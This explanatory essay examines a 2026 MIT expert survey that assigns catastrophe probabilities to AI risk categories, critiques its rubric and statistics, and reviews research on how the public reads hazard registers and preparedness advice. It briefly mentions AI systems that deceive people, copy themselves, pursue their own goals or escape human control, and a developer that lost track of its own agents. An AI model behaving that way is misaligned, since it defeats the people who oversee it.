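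Some of Chin's classifications are doubtful. For example, he labels the reach of the weapons danger "internalized", which he defines as consequences falling mainly on those directly involved, but most victims of a biological attack would be bystanders. This may be a slip, but it suggests that elaborate schemes need the same outside testing as the MIT taxonomies. Chin's paper is one of the 74 frameworks in the repository, where Slattery and colleagues sorted its risks into five subdomains. Readers can find his categories in the database but need the paper to follow his flowcharts.

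Chin does not try to calculate how likely the pathways are. In principle, an analyst could estimate the chance of each step, given that the previous steps had happened, and multiply the results. A pathway with five steps, each with a 50% chance, would have about a 3% chance of being completed. But there may be other routes to the same disaster. With ten independent routes, each as likely as the first, the chance that at least one would be completed is about 27%. An analyst who had found only one of them would underestimate the danger roughly ninefold, even if every figure on the flowchart were correct.

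## How experts attach probabilities to listed AI hazards

Few AI hazards have a long record of past events, so researchers estimate their probabilities by asking people who study AI. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, did this for all 24 categories of harm in the MIT repository. On average, their panel of 272 experts gave 18 of the 24 at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if nobody takes new measures to prevent one.

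### The panel and its three rounds

Panel members needed either two years in a relevant job, for example at an AI laboratory or a government AI agency, or three substantial publications on AI risk. The researchers emailed people in their own database, asked participants to nominate colleagues, approached professional networks and published a self-nomination form. They could track responses only for the first two routes. Through these they invited 826 experts, of whom 163 (20%) completed the survey. If all 163 are on the final panel, about 40% of its members came through the networks or the public form.

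The panellists came from 37 countries, but 79% of those who gave a region were in Europe or North America. Universities employed 45% of those who named an employer, and leading AI companies only 4%. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the study and reviewed its design but, according to the paper, had no influence on the data or the analysis. The paper has 188 authors, many of them panellists and two of them employees of the bank.

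In September 2025 the panellists gave their first estimates and could explain them in writing. In October they saw charts of everyone's answers and anonymous comments, and could revise their estimates then and again in November. 214 people completed all three rounds. Anonymity makes it harder for a famous professor to sway the rest. The survey form contained each person's earlier answers, which saved time but made it easy to leave an estimate unchanged.

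Panellists estimated probabilities only for categories in which they claimed expertise, and the average panellist chose about eight of the 24. The number of raters ranged from 163 for lack of transparency to 34 for environmental harm. Because different groups rated different categories, some of the difference between the estimates for two categories may come from who rated them.

### Five levels of harm

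MIT FutureTech, the research group behind the study, has published the wording of the main question. Panellists estimated how likely a given risk was to cause each of five levels of harm between 2025 and 2030. They divided 100 points among the levels, so 20 points for "catastrophic" meant a 20% chance of catastrophe.

A rubric defined every level for ten kinds of harm. These are four of them:

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democracy | Privacy |
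|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Negligible | at most minor injuries | under $10,000 | at most slight irregularities | at most a contained breach of basic data |
| 2 Minor | serious injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | election interference | breach affecting up to 1,000 people |
| 3 Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | systematic voter suppression | breach affecting up to 1 million people |
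| 4 Severe | up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | authoritarian takeover | breach affecting over 1 million people, or widespread surveillance |
| 5 Catastrophic | over 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion to over $10 trillion | global collapse of democracy | total surveillance state |

The panellists gave answers for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", governments and organisations continue as they are, with no new measures aimed at AI. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce the risks.

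The researchers rank the categories by mean severity. MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood* explains that they calculate this by multiplying the number of each of the five severity levels by its probability and adding the results. This treats every step on the scale as equally large, as multiplying the scores in a risk matrix does. A hazard that is certain to do substantial harm therefore has the same mean severity, 3, as one with an even chance of negligible or catastrophic harm, which most people would find far more alarming. The probability of catastrophe is a better measure for extreme outcomes.

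### What the panel estimated

These are the five categories with the highest mean severity:

| Category | Mean severity | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | 95% interval | Chance with mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% | 12% |
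| Centralisation of power | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% | 5–10% |

"Dangerous capabilities" covers systems that can, for example, deceive people, design weapons or copy themselves, whether the harm comes from misuse, the system's own goals or an accident. "Competitive dynamics" means companies or countries race one another and release unsafe systems.

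The order of the five means little because they are within 0.05 points of each other. False information ranks fifth, even though the panel gave AI systems that pursue their own goals a higher chance of catastrophe, about 17%. The intervals also overlap, so the study cannot establish which of the five is most likely to cause catastrophe.

To calculate the intervals, the researchers repeatedly drew random samples from the panel's answers and recorded how much the average changed. The intervals estimate how much the average might differ with another panel of similar people. They do not account for the possibility that such people are generally too worried or too calm. The interval for false information extends below 10%, so it is uncertain whether that category belongs among the 18. Saeri and colleagues say they use 10% only as a reference level, and that small changes to the rubric could move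 a category across it.

The mean of 21.5% is the average probability the experts gave to a catastrophe, not the share of experts who predicted one. MIT's *Delphi findings*, the project's own chart page, misleadingly describes its bars as "the percentage who chose Catastrophic", although nobody had to choose a single level. If 80 people out of 100 answered 4% and the other 20 answered 90%, the mean would be about 21%, even though nobody gave an answer close to that. The real panel disagreed most about the extremes. On AI systems that pursue their own goals, one panellist considered a catastrophe quite likely without new safeguards, while another argued that AI has no goals of its own.

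People often use Delphi studies to reach a consensus, but the researchers did not test for one on severity because they considered the usual tests unsuitable for answers spread over five levels. The percentages are averages of opinions that still differed after three rounds.

With pragmatic mitigations, mean severity fell by between 0.36 and 0.53 points in every category. The chance of catastrophe remained at 5% or more in all 24 categories and above 10% in five. It was 12% for dangerous capabilities, for weapons and cyberattacks, and for environmental harm, and 11% for inequality and unemployment and for centralisation of power.

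That last result includes the welfare of AI systems, which should probably not count. The rubric has no column for harm to an AI system, so the researchers told panellists to adapt the human rights column. Many found this difficult, and some said their ratings reflected confusion about the question. The researchers therefore left the category out of their charts, and they warn against taking its low ratings to mean that the subject is unimportant. The same confusion makes its probability of 5% or more weak evidence of danger.

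In a separate question, every panellist could choose up to three of the 24 categories as top concerns, whether or not they had claimed expertise. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8%, followed by centralisation of power with 23.5%. Both categories also ranked near the top for severity, which suggests that their positions do not depend entirely on who rated them. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth among the concerns but twentieth for severity.

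### What "catastrophic" covers

The rubric's "catastrophic" level includes both human extinction and a loss of $100 billion, which is less than a thousandth of the world's annual economic output. A panellist who gives "catastrophic" a 20% probability might mean either, or something in between, and the published averages do not separate them.

The thresholds also make the top level much easier to reach through financial losses than through deaths. A million deaths correspond to $100 billion, or $100,000 per death, compared with about £10 million per death at the boundary of the British register's top band. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that panellists may have focused on the kind of harm that was easiest to quantify. Some of the 21.5% for dangerous capabilities may therefore have little to do with mass death.

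After six experts piloted the survey, the researchers raised the financial threshold from $10 billion to $100 billion, partly because some hazards, such as cybercrime, already cause more than $10 billion of damage a year. They did not raise the top of the "severe" level to match, so a loss of $50 billion falls between levels. One panellist asked where such losses belonged. The researchers had considered adding a sixth level but decided it would make the survey more tiring without making it much more precise.

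Panellists could also add up losses over the whole five years, whereas California's SB 53 counts only harm from a single incident. Several comments on fraud and cyberattacks put the catastrophic threshold at $20 billion a year, presumably $100 billion divided by five. One commenter says that losses from scams using AI already exceed it. If so, panellists who gave fraud a high probability were mostly predicting that a familiar crime would continue.

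Another panellist objected that the rubric counts losses but not gains. If a million software engineers who earn $100,000 each are out of work for a year, they lose $100 billion between them. That is a catastrophe under the rubric, even if everyone else gains more than the engineers lose.

Intangible harms are even harder to rate. Election interference counts as only "minor", the same level as a $10,000 loss. The researchers concede that lasting authoritarian rule over the world may be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million. They based the rubric on two existing scales and found no better one. They think agreeing on the levels would require a separate Delphi study.

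### The missing comparison with a world without AI

Vasco Grilo, commenting on Slattery's (2026) online announcement, *[New Paper] Prioritizing Risks from AI*, asked how much the experts' probabilities would change if the question covered every source of risk instead of AI alone. If they hardly changed, AI might not have increased the danger. People might associate AI with every danger because it is becoming part of almost everything.

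One panellist had a similar doubt and gave a medical example. Doctors use a statistical formula to estimate how well a patient's kidneys work. Some versions overestimate kidney function in certain groups, whose members then miss out on transplants and may die. The alternative could be an expensive blood test that the same patients' insurance does not cover. The panellist wanted to know whether to count all the deaths that follow from the formula or only those that a realistic alternative would prevent.

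The survey asked about harm "from" each risk. This wording excludes disasters unrelated to AI but leaves unclear whether panellists should count harm that would have happened without it. Suppose cybercrime has a 15% chance of doing catastrophic damage without AI and a 20% chance with it. AI then adds five percentage points, but a panellist could reasonably answer 20% because criminals will use AI in almost any large attack. A bank preparing for attacks needs to know the total risk, but a government deciding whether to restrict AI needs to know the increase, which the study does not provide.

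The objection is strongest for problems that predate AI, such as fraud, inequality and environmental damage. It hardly applies to the danger of AI systems pursuing their own goals, because that danger would not exist without AI.

### Two loosely defined futures

The 21.5% estimate for dangerous capabilities applies only if nobody added any measures against AI risks after September 2025. Governments and companies have since added some, including SB 53, so the estimate is not a forecast for 2030. The researchers did not ask how likely each scenario was. Someone who thought the two scenarios equally likely would put the chance of catastrophe from dangerous capabilities at about 17%, halfway between the two estimates.

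Saeri and colleagues kept the description of pragmatic mitigations short because they feared that a figure, such as a share of national income, would influence the answers without meaning much even to experts. They accept that panellists may have imagined different policies as a result, and the comments support this. One panellist assumed that most of the benefit would come from slower AI progress and compulsory security at laboratories. Another thought that "cost-effective" ruled out too much, since nobody limits nuclear safety in this way. A third noticed that the effect of mitigations was about five percentage points and wondered whether people had just picked a round number.

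This makes the fall in each estimate hard to interpret. For dangerous capabilities and competitive dynamics, the estimated chance of catastrophe fell by about ten percentage points, more than for most other categories. Panellists may think these dangers are easier to reduce, or that work on them has already begun. These estimates may also have fallen further because they started higher. The researchers say that their study design cannot distinguish between these explanations.

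### Why the percentages cannot be added

Eighteen risks of 10% each can't be added to get the chance that at least one occurs, because the sum is 180%. If the 18 were independent, the chance of avoiding all of them would be 0.9<sup>18</sup>, or about 15%, and the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 85%. A journalist could easily put that figure in a headline, but the panel did not give it. Saeri and colleagues state that they did not assess the joint probability and that the catastrophes are probably correlated.

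Correlation between catastrophes can greatly change the chance that at least one happens. Suppose there is a 20% chance that AI development goes badly wrong. If it does, each of the 18 catastrophes has a 50% chance of happening, and if it does not, none of them can happen. Each still has a 10% chance overall, but the chance of at least one is now only about 20%. The expected number of catastrophes is 1.8 with or without the correlation, but with it they tend to happen together.

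The repository's categories also overlap, so one disaster can count several times. One panellist gave "governance failure" a 40% chance of catastrophe because it leads to races between developers and unsafe products, and mentioned autonomous weapons that countries develop in secret. A war with such weapons could appear under governance failure, competition, weapons and dangerous capabilities. Another panellist instead gave lack of transparency a low rating, reasoning that other categories already cover its consequences.

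Counting the categories that have reached the catastrophic level by 2030 would be one way to check the panel's estimates, though a count of zero would be only weak evidence against them. If the business-as-usual estimates are accurate and the world follows that scenario, the expected count is about two or more of the 24 categories, regardless of how correlated they are. In the correlated example, however, the count would still be zero four times out of five.

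### Lower figures from forecasting tournaments

Other groups have given far smaller probabilities. In forecasting tournaments, participants estimate the chances of future events and sometimes try to persuade one another. Saeri and colleagues compare their results with those of two such projects, including the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, reported in 2023. The tournament estimates for a catastrophe by 2030 range from 0.01% to 0.35%. The panel's estimate for dangerous capabilities, 21.5%, is about 60 times the highest of these.

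The tournaments defined a catastrophe much more strictly. One counted only events that killed more than 800 million people, while the panel's threshold was one million deaths or a large enough loss of money, rights or privacy. How much of the gap this explains depends on what share of the panel's catastrophes would meet the stricter definition. If one in 100 would kill more than 800 million people, the panel's 21.5% falls to about 0.2%, which is within the tournaments' range. If one in five would, it falls to about 4%, which is more than ten times their highest figure. The two sets of estimates are therefore compatible for someone who expects AI disasters to be mostly financial, but not for someone who thinks an out-of-control AI system would probably kill almost everybody.

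The tournament questions also covered AI as a whole, while the 21.5% figure is for only one of 24 categories, so the disagreement is larger than it looks. The difference in timing may make it smaller, since the panel answered more than two years after the tournament's report and had seen much more capable systems.

The researchers describe their results as "broadly consistent" with forecasting platforms "within an order of magnitude". They cite a question on Metaculus, a public forecasting website, about whether AI will cause 1,000 deaths or $200 billion in losses. Within a factor of ten, a forecast of about 2% would count as consistent with 21.5%. The Metaculus question also has a far lower threshold for deaths and a higher one for financial losses. The comparison therefore offers little support for the panel's figures.

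#### Whether the panel was too worried

Some of the gap may come from who took part. People who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than their colleagues, and people often specialise in a danger because they take it seriously. Panellists also rated the categories they specialised in. Saeri and colleagues list all of these as limitations of their study, and cite research in which subject experts gave extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions.

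They reply that generalists could not tell 24 technical categories apart. This is a good reason to have specialists do the ranking, where subject knowledge matters most. It is less convincing for the percentages, because someone can understand computer viruses very well and still be poor at judging whether 5% or 20% is the better estimate. If superforecasters answered the same question with the same rubric, researchers could separate the effect of the definition from the effect of who answered.

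### Who is exposed and who should act

The panel also rated, on five-point scales, how vulnerable seven kinds of actor are to each risk and how responsible they are for addressing it. Users of AI and other affected people received median vulnerability ratings of 4 or 5 in nearly every category. For responsibility, the affected public received only 2 or 3, while developers of general-purpose AI and the bodies that govern it, such as regulators, mostly received 4 or 5. Companies that supply computing power and data were among the least vulnerable. The panel considered information, finance and national security the most exposed of 14 economic sectors.

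These results deserve more confidence than the probabilities in one respect, because the researchers tested the results, but not the probabilities, for consensus. They generally required at least 90% of ratings to be within one point of the median. Panellists agreed most about extreme cases, with 81% of the "extremely vulnerable" ratings meeting the test, compared with 14% of the "moderately vulnerable" ones.

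Some of the disagreement was about what responsibility means, which better data would not resolve. One panellist rated governments as only minimally responsible for fraud, arguing that a judge is not responsible for crimes. Another wanted to hold users responsible, comparing general-purpose AI to a knife, which a manufacturer cannot make safe without making it useless.

The researchers use the probabilities to argue for compulsory rules. They write that "many" frameworks for managing risk would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable. On its public website, the MIT AI Risk Initiative changes "many" to "most established". One of the frameworks cited in the paper is an American guide to dam safety. Engineers can inspect a dam and consult flood records, whereas the researchers describe the panel's figures as beliefs, not measured frequencies. Even if the panel's estimate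 were ten times too high, a 2% chance of a million deaths in five years would still justify expensive precautions. The argument is much weaker for a worldwide loss of $100 billion, because preventive measures could cost more than that.

The study is less useful for choosing those measures, because the researchers did not ask which ones would work or what they would cost. The most severe category is therefore not necessarily the one where spending would do the most good.

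### The World Economic Forum's ranking

The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* gives no probabilities. It uses a survey to rank dangers of every kind, from wars to extreme weather, by how severe respondents expect them to be. Adverse outcomes of AI rank 30th over the next two years and fifth over the next ten.

The respondents evidently expect AI to become more harmful relative to other dangers. The longer period alone cannot explain the change, because it gives every other danger more time too. Some of the difference probably comes from how the Forum divides its list. False information and cyber insecurity have their own entries, so a respondent who worries about faked videos or automated hacking in the next two years can report that worry without giving AI a high score. The harms left under AI are more likely to be slower or more speculative.

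A jump of 25 places may also reflect a small change in the scores. Suppose 25 dangers score between 4.0 and 4.5 on a seven-point scale, and four others score above 4.6. A danger that scored 3.9 would rank 30th, and a rise to 4.6 would move it to fifth. A rise from 1 to 4.6 could produce the same jump in rank, although it would be a far greater change of opinion.

AI's 30th place in the Forum's ranking is consistent with the MIT panel's 18 categories at 10% or more, because the surveys measured different things. The panel judged 24 kinds of harm from AI against a fixed scale, so all of them could score high at once. The Forum's survey ranks AI against other dangers, such as wars and extreme weather, so AI could come 30th even if respondents considered every danger on the list severe.

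## How readers understand hazard lists, numbers and advice

Experts who rate AI hazards work from definitions and a fixed scale. Most readers of a published list see only a name, a short description and perhaps a word such as "unlikely", and they interpret these using what they already know and fear. Psychologists have studied such reactions since the 1970s, mostly to older dangers such as nuclear power and disease. Several of their findings still suggest how people will read a list of AI hazards.

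### Dread and unfamiliarity

The psychologist Paul Slovic summarised the early research in *Perception of Risk* (1987). In one study, several groups of Americans ranked 30 activities and technologies by how risky they were. Forty members of the League of Women Voters, a civic organisation, and 30 students both put nuclear power first. Fifteen specialists in risk assessment put it 20th and motor vehicles first. The two lay groups estimated that nuclear power caused fewer deaths in an average year than anything else on the list, but they worried about how bad an accident could be.

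Slovic and his colleagues also collected ratings of 81 hazards on 18 characteristics, and found that two broad dimensions accounted for much of the variation. A hazard scores high on "dread" if people consider it uncontrollable, fatal, potentially catastrophic and unfair in whom it hurts. It scores high on "unknown risk" if they consider it new, hard to observe, slow to show its effects and poorly understood by scientists. Dread mattered more than unknown risk. People thought hazards with higher dread scores were riskier, and wanted them regulated more strictly.

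An AI system that escapes human control would presumably score high on both dimensions, while fraud with a faked voice would score much lower on dread. Readers who see both hazards on a list will probably worry more about the escaped system, even though voice fraud already costs people money. This can be reasonable, because people may care about how bad the worst outcome could be and whether the victims accepted the danger, and average annual deaths don't measure either.

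Fox-Glassman and Weber repeated the original research with an American online sample in *What Makes Risk Acceptable?* (2016) and found much the same two dimensions. But Lennart Sjöberg argued in *Factors in Risk Perception* (2000) that such models explain only about 20% of the differences in individuals' perceptions of risk. The early results looked stronger because researchers had averaged answers across whole groups. Dread therefore helps predict which hazards will alarm the public, but does not reliably predict how alarmed a particular reader will be.

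Slovic also noticed that some accidents matter mainly as signals. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant killed nobody at the time but led to much stricter regulation and damaged the whole industry, because people took it as evidence that engineers did not fully understand the technology. The break-in at Hugging Face could have a similar effect. Its direct damage was small by the standards of a national register, but it showed that a leading developer could lose track of its own agents for days.

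### How alarm spreads

Few people will read a risk register. Most will hear about it from a journalist, an employer or a friend, any of whom may change the message. Roger Kasperson and colleagues described this process in *The Social Amplification of Risk* (1988). In their framework, scientists, news organisations, officials and campaign groups act as "stations" that strengthen or weaken a signal about a hazard. The public's response can then cause further harm, such as lost sales or falling house prices, far from the original event.

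Several of the same researchers later examined 128 hazardous events in the United States. Press coverage was roughly proportional to the physical damage, but public concern depended more on how many people had been exposed to a danger than on how many it had injured. If the same is true of AI, a fault in a widely used model could cause great concern before it hurt anybody, because it would expose millions of people at once.

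Critics have complained that the framework is too loose to make firm predictions, but experiments have clarified the part about how messages change as people pass them on. In *Bad News Has Wings* (2018), Jagiello and Hills arranged people in chains of eight. The first person read balanced articles about either nuclear power (a high-dread subject) or food additives (a low-dread one), then wrote a message for the second person, who wrote one for the third, and so on. The messages became more negative along the chain, especially those about nuclear power. The sixth person in some chains also received the original articles, but this did not remove the bias.

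The Scotsman's report on Britain's first register similarly presented the planners' worst case as a forecast. The experiment suggests that putting the full document online will do little to correct such a story. Officials have more influence over the first sentence of an entry, which journalists are most likely to repeat.

### What a list makes people notice

The way a list divides hazards can also change how likely they seem. Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler tested this in *Support Theory* (1994) by asking 120 Stanford students for the chance that a randomly chosen death in the United States had a particular cause. For "natural causes" as a single category, the average answer was 58%. When students judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, the answers added up to 73%. For unnatural causes, the single estimate was 32% and the separate ones added up to 53%.

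Tversky and Koehler's explanation is that people judge descriptions of events, and a more detailed description brings more evidence to mind. They called the strength of this evidence "support". The judged probability of A, when the alternative is B, is then

P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)),

where s(A) and s(B) are the support for each. Suppose "a major cyber attack" has a support of 2 for some reader and "no major cyber attack" has a support of 8. The reader will put the chance of an attack at 2/10, or 20%. If the register instead names attacks on water companies, police systems and data centres, and each has a support of 1, the total for an attack rises to 3. The judged chance is now 3/11, or about 27%, although the attackers are no more capable than before.

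Sloman and colleagues (2004) later found limits to this result in *Typical Versus Atypical Unpacking and Superadditive Probability Judgment*. Naming typical examples within a single description did not change people's probability estimates, and naming unusual ones lowered them. People who read "pneumonia, diabetes, cirrhosis or any other disease" apparently thought about the minor diseases and forgot the major ones. The original effect is more dependable when people estimate each item separately, which is how most registers present their hazards.

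People tend to underestimate hazards that a list leaves out. In *Fault Trees* (1978), Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein showed people a diagram of reasons why a car might fail to start and asked how often each was the cause. With the full diagram, people attributed about 8% of failures to "all other problems". When the researchers removed three of the main branches, that share should have risen to about 47%, but it rose to only 14%. Experienced mechanics made much the same mistake.

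The British register meets both conditions. Its 2025 edition had eight entries headed "cyber attack", each for a different target, and the next edition added three. The register has no entry for an AI system that causes harm without a malicious user. Readers are therefore likely to overestimate the combined chance of the listed attacks and to give too little thought to the missing hazard, even if they know the list is incomplete.

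The MIT panel may have been affected too, because its members judged overlapping categories one at a time. This would help explain why their estimates were so much higher than those of forecasters who answered one question about AI as a whole, though differences in definition probably account for more of the gap.

### Words for probability

Climate scientists face the same problem as people who write hazard registers. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research, uses fixed phrases for probability. "Very likely" means a chance above 90%, and "very unlikely" a chance below 10%. David Budescu and colleagues showed sentences from IPCC reports to more than 10,000 people in 24 countries and 17 languages, and asked what probability the IPCC meant. Their paper, *The Interpretation of IPCC Probabilistic Statements Around the World* (2014),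 reports that the answers were too close to 50%. People took "very likely" to mean a lower probability than the IPCC intended, and "very unlikely" a higher one. Adding numbers beside the phrases improved the answers in every country, though many were still outside the official range.

Readers understand probability phrases better when the numbers appear right beside them. In *Verbal Probabilities* (2019), Wintle and colleagues tested how 924 people interpreted the phrases that American intelligence analysts use. Without numbers, 32% of interpretations agreed with the official meaning, compared with 66% when the range followed each phrase in brackets. A link to a table of definitions, or a box that appeared when the reader pointed at the phrase, gave no substantial improvement. People who need a definition often don't realise it, so a table in a methods chapter will not help them much.

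People also assign a higher probability to the same phrase when the outcome is worse, as Harris and Corner found in *Communicating Environmental Risks* (2011). This is a problem for a document about catastrophes, because an "unlikely" catastrophe sounds more probable than an "unlikely" inconvenience.

Britain's labels are particularly confusing because officials have called the 5–25% band both "highly unlikely" and "High". The UK Government's 2026 guide puts the percentage next to "High", the format that worked best in the experiments, but it describes a total power failure as "highly unlikely" with no number. Readers who look up that phrase in the Cabinet Office's 2025 table will conclude that a power failure has the same chance as the pandemic.

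Professionals repeat these labels without the numbers. The BCI told its members that a pandemic and a loss of drinking water have "a high likelihood of occurring". The likelihood is high only compared with the rest of the register. Even at the top of its band, the pandemic scenario has only a 25% chance of happening in the next five years.

Numbers have another advantage when an improbable event happens. In *When Unlikely Outcomes Occur* (2019), Jenkins, Harris and Lark found that people lost less confidence in a forecaster who had given a number than in one who had called the event "unlikely".

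### Admitting uncertainty

Officials may worry that readers will trust them less if they publish a range instead of a single figure. Van der Bles and colleagues tested this in five experiments with 5,780 people in total, reported in *The Effects of Communicating Uncertainty on Public Trust in Facts and Numbers* (2020). Some people saw a single figure, some saw it with a numerical range, and in several of the experiments others read a sentence saying that the true figure might be higher or lower. One experiment used a real BBC News website article about unemployment. Readers noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the number and its source fell only slightly, and most of the fall came from the verbal version.

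These experiments concerned facts such as the number of people out of work, which statisticians can measure with a known margin of error. Estimates for AI hazards are uncertain mainly because experts disagree. *A Review of the Effects of Uncertainty in Public Science Communication* (Gustafson and Rice, 2020) found that statements of measurement error usually did no harm or even helped, whereas reports of disagreement among experts often reduced belief or trust. An honest entry on loss of control would have to report a wide range of estimates and the disagreement among experts, so it would probably lose some readers' trust.

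Trust may fall further if officials hide uncertainty and events then expose it. In *The Negative Consequences of Failing to Communicate Uncertainties During a Pandemic* (2022), Batteux and colleagues gave people in Britain either a confident or a cautious announcement about Covid-19 vaccines, then told them that the vaccines worked less well than expected. Trust fell more among those who had read the confident version. AI estimates will probably need frequent correction, so caution is a better choice for officials who expect to publish again.

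### Why warnings need advice

A reader who accepts that a danger is serious may still do nothing about it. Kim Witte, a communication researcher, proposed in 1992 that people who feel threatened consider whether some action would work and whether they can take it. In her account, those who believe both try to control the danger. The others try to control their fear, by avoiding the subject or deciding that the warning is exaggerated. Information about what people can do to reduce a risk, and whether it works, is called efficacy information.

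In *Appealing to Fear* (2015), the largest test of such ideas, Tannenbaum and colleagues combined 248 samples totalling 27,372 people. Frightening messages changed attitudes, intentions and behaviour by an average of 0.29 standard deviations, a fairly small effect. The average was 0.43 for messages that included efficacy information, and messages without it still had an effect of 0.21.

By contrast, *Threatening Communication* (Peters, Ruiter and Kok, 2013) found that a stronger threat changed behaviour only when efficacy was high. It included only experiments that varied both threat and efficacy and measured what people did. The two analyses may differ partly because attitudes and intentions are easier to change than behaviour. The 2013 analysis is more relevant to a government that wants households to store water, although it rests on far fewer studies.

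Wood and colleagues (2012), in *Communicating Actionable Risk for Terrorism and Other Hazards*, analysed a telephone survey of about 3,300 American households. The best predictors of preparation for disasters were how much advice people had received about specific actions and whether they had seen others take them. Wood and colleagues concluded that officials should spend less effort describing dangers and more describing what to do.

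A one-time survey cannot establish this, since people who have already prepared may remember more advice and notice other people's supplies. Still, van Valkengoed and Steg found a similar pattern in *Meta-Analyses of Factors Motivating Climate Change Adaptation Behaviour* (2019), which covers 106 studies in 23 countries. Preparation was most closely associated with negative feelings about the danger, belief that the measures work, confidence in one's ability to take them, and other people's behaviour. Knowledge of the hazard was only weakly related to preparation.

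### What Britain offers its public

By this standard, the register alone would do little to prepare households. The Cabinet Office wrote the 2025 chapter on individuals for organisations that pass advice on to the public, and relied on separate campaigns for particular dangers, such as "Run, Hide and Tell" for terrorist attacks. But professional and public readers are not clearly separated. Gwent Prepared's *UK 2026 National Risk Register Published* (2026), an announcement by a group of local emergency planners in Wales, calls the new edition a "public facing assessment" intended to improve awareness.

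The 2026 register comes with a short guide for new readers, which the Cabinet Office says it added to reach "wider audiences". The guide explains worst-case scenarios and the matrix in plain language, and has a table of local priorities across England, from coastal floods in Norfolk to fuel deliveries in rural Cumbria. It also describes six "spotlight" risks in more detail: a pandemic, hostile states, loss of water, loss of power, terrorism and flooding. For each, the UK Government suggests actions for businesses and voluntary groups. A company might test its backup generators, for instance. The guide has no equivalent list for householders, who have to follow a link to another website.

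The government has since given that website, Prepare, a new name and design but kept much of the advice. The resilience campaign that ministers announced in July began on 22 October 2026 under the name "Be Ready". According to the Cabinet Office's *Households encouraged to take small, simple steps to stay prepared* (2026), this is the first stage of a three-year effort. More than 500 organisations have agreed to spread the message, and radio and social media advertisements will target older people and families with young children. Defence Online had also reported plans for materials for schools and colleges.

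The main addition is a simple target of three days' supplies. The UK government's *Be Ready Checklist* (2026) recommends three litres of drinking water per person per day, food that needs no cooking, a torch, a radio, cash and essential medicines. It suggests buying an extra item or two on normal shopping trips and checking expiry dates every six months. The UK government's *Be ready for emergencies* (2026), the accompanying web page, notes that many steps cost nothing and that some people will manage only a few of them. The guidance gives good efficacy information about people's ability to take these steps, but much less about whether the steps work, beyond stating that three days' supplies help people manage while support reaches those who need it most.

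The UK government quietly launched its campaign advising households to stock up on food and water. The National's *UK government advises stockpiling water and food* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the prime minister, Andy Burnham, had delayed the campaign because it might seem a pessimistic start to his time in office. No minister had planned to speak at the launch, and the defence secretary, Wes Streeting, revealed the campaign when journalists questioned him. He later said people should be "alert but not alarmed" and that no specific threat had prompted the advice, according to Eastern Eye's *UK households urged to stock up on food and water*.

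#### Early signs of a response

Shoppers seem to have noticed anyway. The National Wales' *Sales of tinned food and bottled water jump after 'Be Ready' campaign* (2026) gives figures from Worldpanel, a market research company, for the ten days to 2 November:

| Product | 2025 | 2026 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottled water | £13.6 million | £22.8 million | 67% |
| Tinned and jarred goods | £58.2 million | £79.5 million | 37% |
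| Hand sanitiser | £497,000 | £908,000 | 83% |

Worldpanel attributes the growth to more people adding the recommended items to their weekly shop and says there was no panic buying. This is some evidence that specific advice changes behaviour without causing a rush on the shops.

However, the comparison has no control group and cannot separate the effect of the checklist from that of the news coverage. The figures are also in pounds, so they include any rise in prices. The extra spending totalled about £31 million, or just over £1 for each of Britain's roughly 28 million households, which is far less than the cost of three days' food and water. Most households probably bought nothing extra, and some that did may already have eaten it.

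Surveys may provide better evidence. Outlook India's *Is Britain Preparing For A Major Crisis?* reports research cited by the government in which only 13% of people felt prepared for an emergency that cut off essential services and 84% wanted more information from the government. The Cabinet Office's *UK Public Survey of Risk Perception, Resilience and Preparedness* (2026) covered more than 10,000 adults between February and May, before the campaign began. If the government repeats the survey in 2027, it can compare the new answers with these and ask what supplies people still have rather than what they once bought.

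The UK government's emergency advice to households makes little mention of AI. The front page of its *Prepare* site named floods, fires and power cuts, and the site's replacement, *Are you emergency ready?* (2026), begins with severe weather and cyber attacks. Neither front page mentions AI. This is sensible, because a household that has lost its water does not need to know what software the attacker used. But people who read in the register that AI is making attacks easier are not told by the campaign that the same nine litres of water per person would help after an AI-assisted attack too.

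### One entry written two ways

The new register entry on a cyber attack against a water company can show how much depends on presentation. The two versions below are illustrations, not official wording. They use the scenario and scores that Infosecurity Magazine reported and the government's own household advice. The first uses labels and describes only the threat:

> AI is helping criminals and hostile states to attack essential services. An attacker could break into a water company's control systems, install destructive software and disrupt supplies to many people. People could die, and recovery could take several months. The likelihood is high and the impact is moderate.

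The second puts numbers in the text and adds advice:

> There is a 5–25% chance that a cyber attack will severely disrupt a British water company in the next two years, and a 75–95% chance that this will not happen. In the severe case that planners prepare for, up to 200 people could die and recovery could take several months. AI makes such attacks faster and easier, but the estimate does not show how much of the risk is due to AI. Water companies are responsible for protecting their systems. You can prepare by keeping nine litres of drinking water at home for each person, enough for three days. If you may need extra help, you can also join your supplier's Priority Services Register. These steps will not prevent an attack, and your water would run out in a long disruption, but preparing will give emergency services time to reach the people who need them most.

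The first version is consistent with the official assessment but would probably give a reader the wrong idea. "High" next to a description of deaths suggests that they are more likely than not. The opening combines a new technology with a hidden enemy, both of which tend to increase dread, and the reader learns of nothing they can do about either. A reader who doesn't know the scale would also find "moderate" a strange word for up to 200 deaths.

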